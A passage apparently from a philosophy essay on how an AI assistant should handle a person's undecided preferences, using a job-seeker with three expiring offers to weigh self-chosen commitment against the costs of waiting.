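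Other philosophers have made similar points about individuals. According to a commenter on Armstrong's post, Hilary Putnam observed that a person whose preference is not yet determined may value forming it by her own free choice. Ruth Chang has argued that when options are on a par, people can settle a hard choice by committing to one, and that the commitment gives them a new reason for it. An assistant that accepted a job on the job-seeker's behalf could not give her that reason, even if it correctly predicted which job she would have committed to.

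But doing nothing also affects the outcome. If she already works in job A and the other two offers expire on Friday, an assistant that stays silent until Saturday leaves her in job A. If she has no job and all three offers expire, she stays unemployed, which she likes less than any of the three jobs. That result is worse under every repair, so waiting can go against the part of her values that is not in conflict.

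Waiting is easier to justify when she can still choose any of the jobs afterward. The assistant could remind her of the deadlines and, with her permission, ask the three employers for another week. If she loses nothing by waiting, the delay is consistent with all three repairs.
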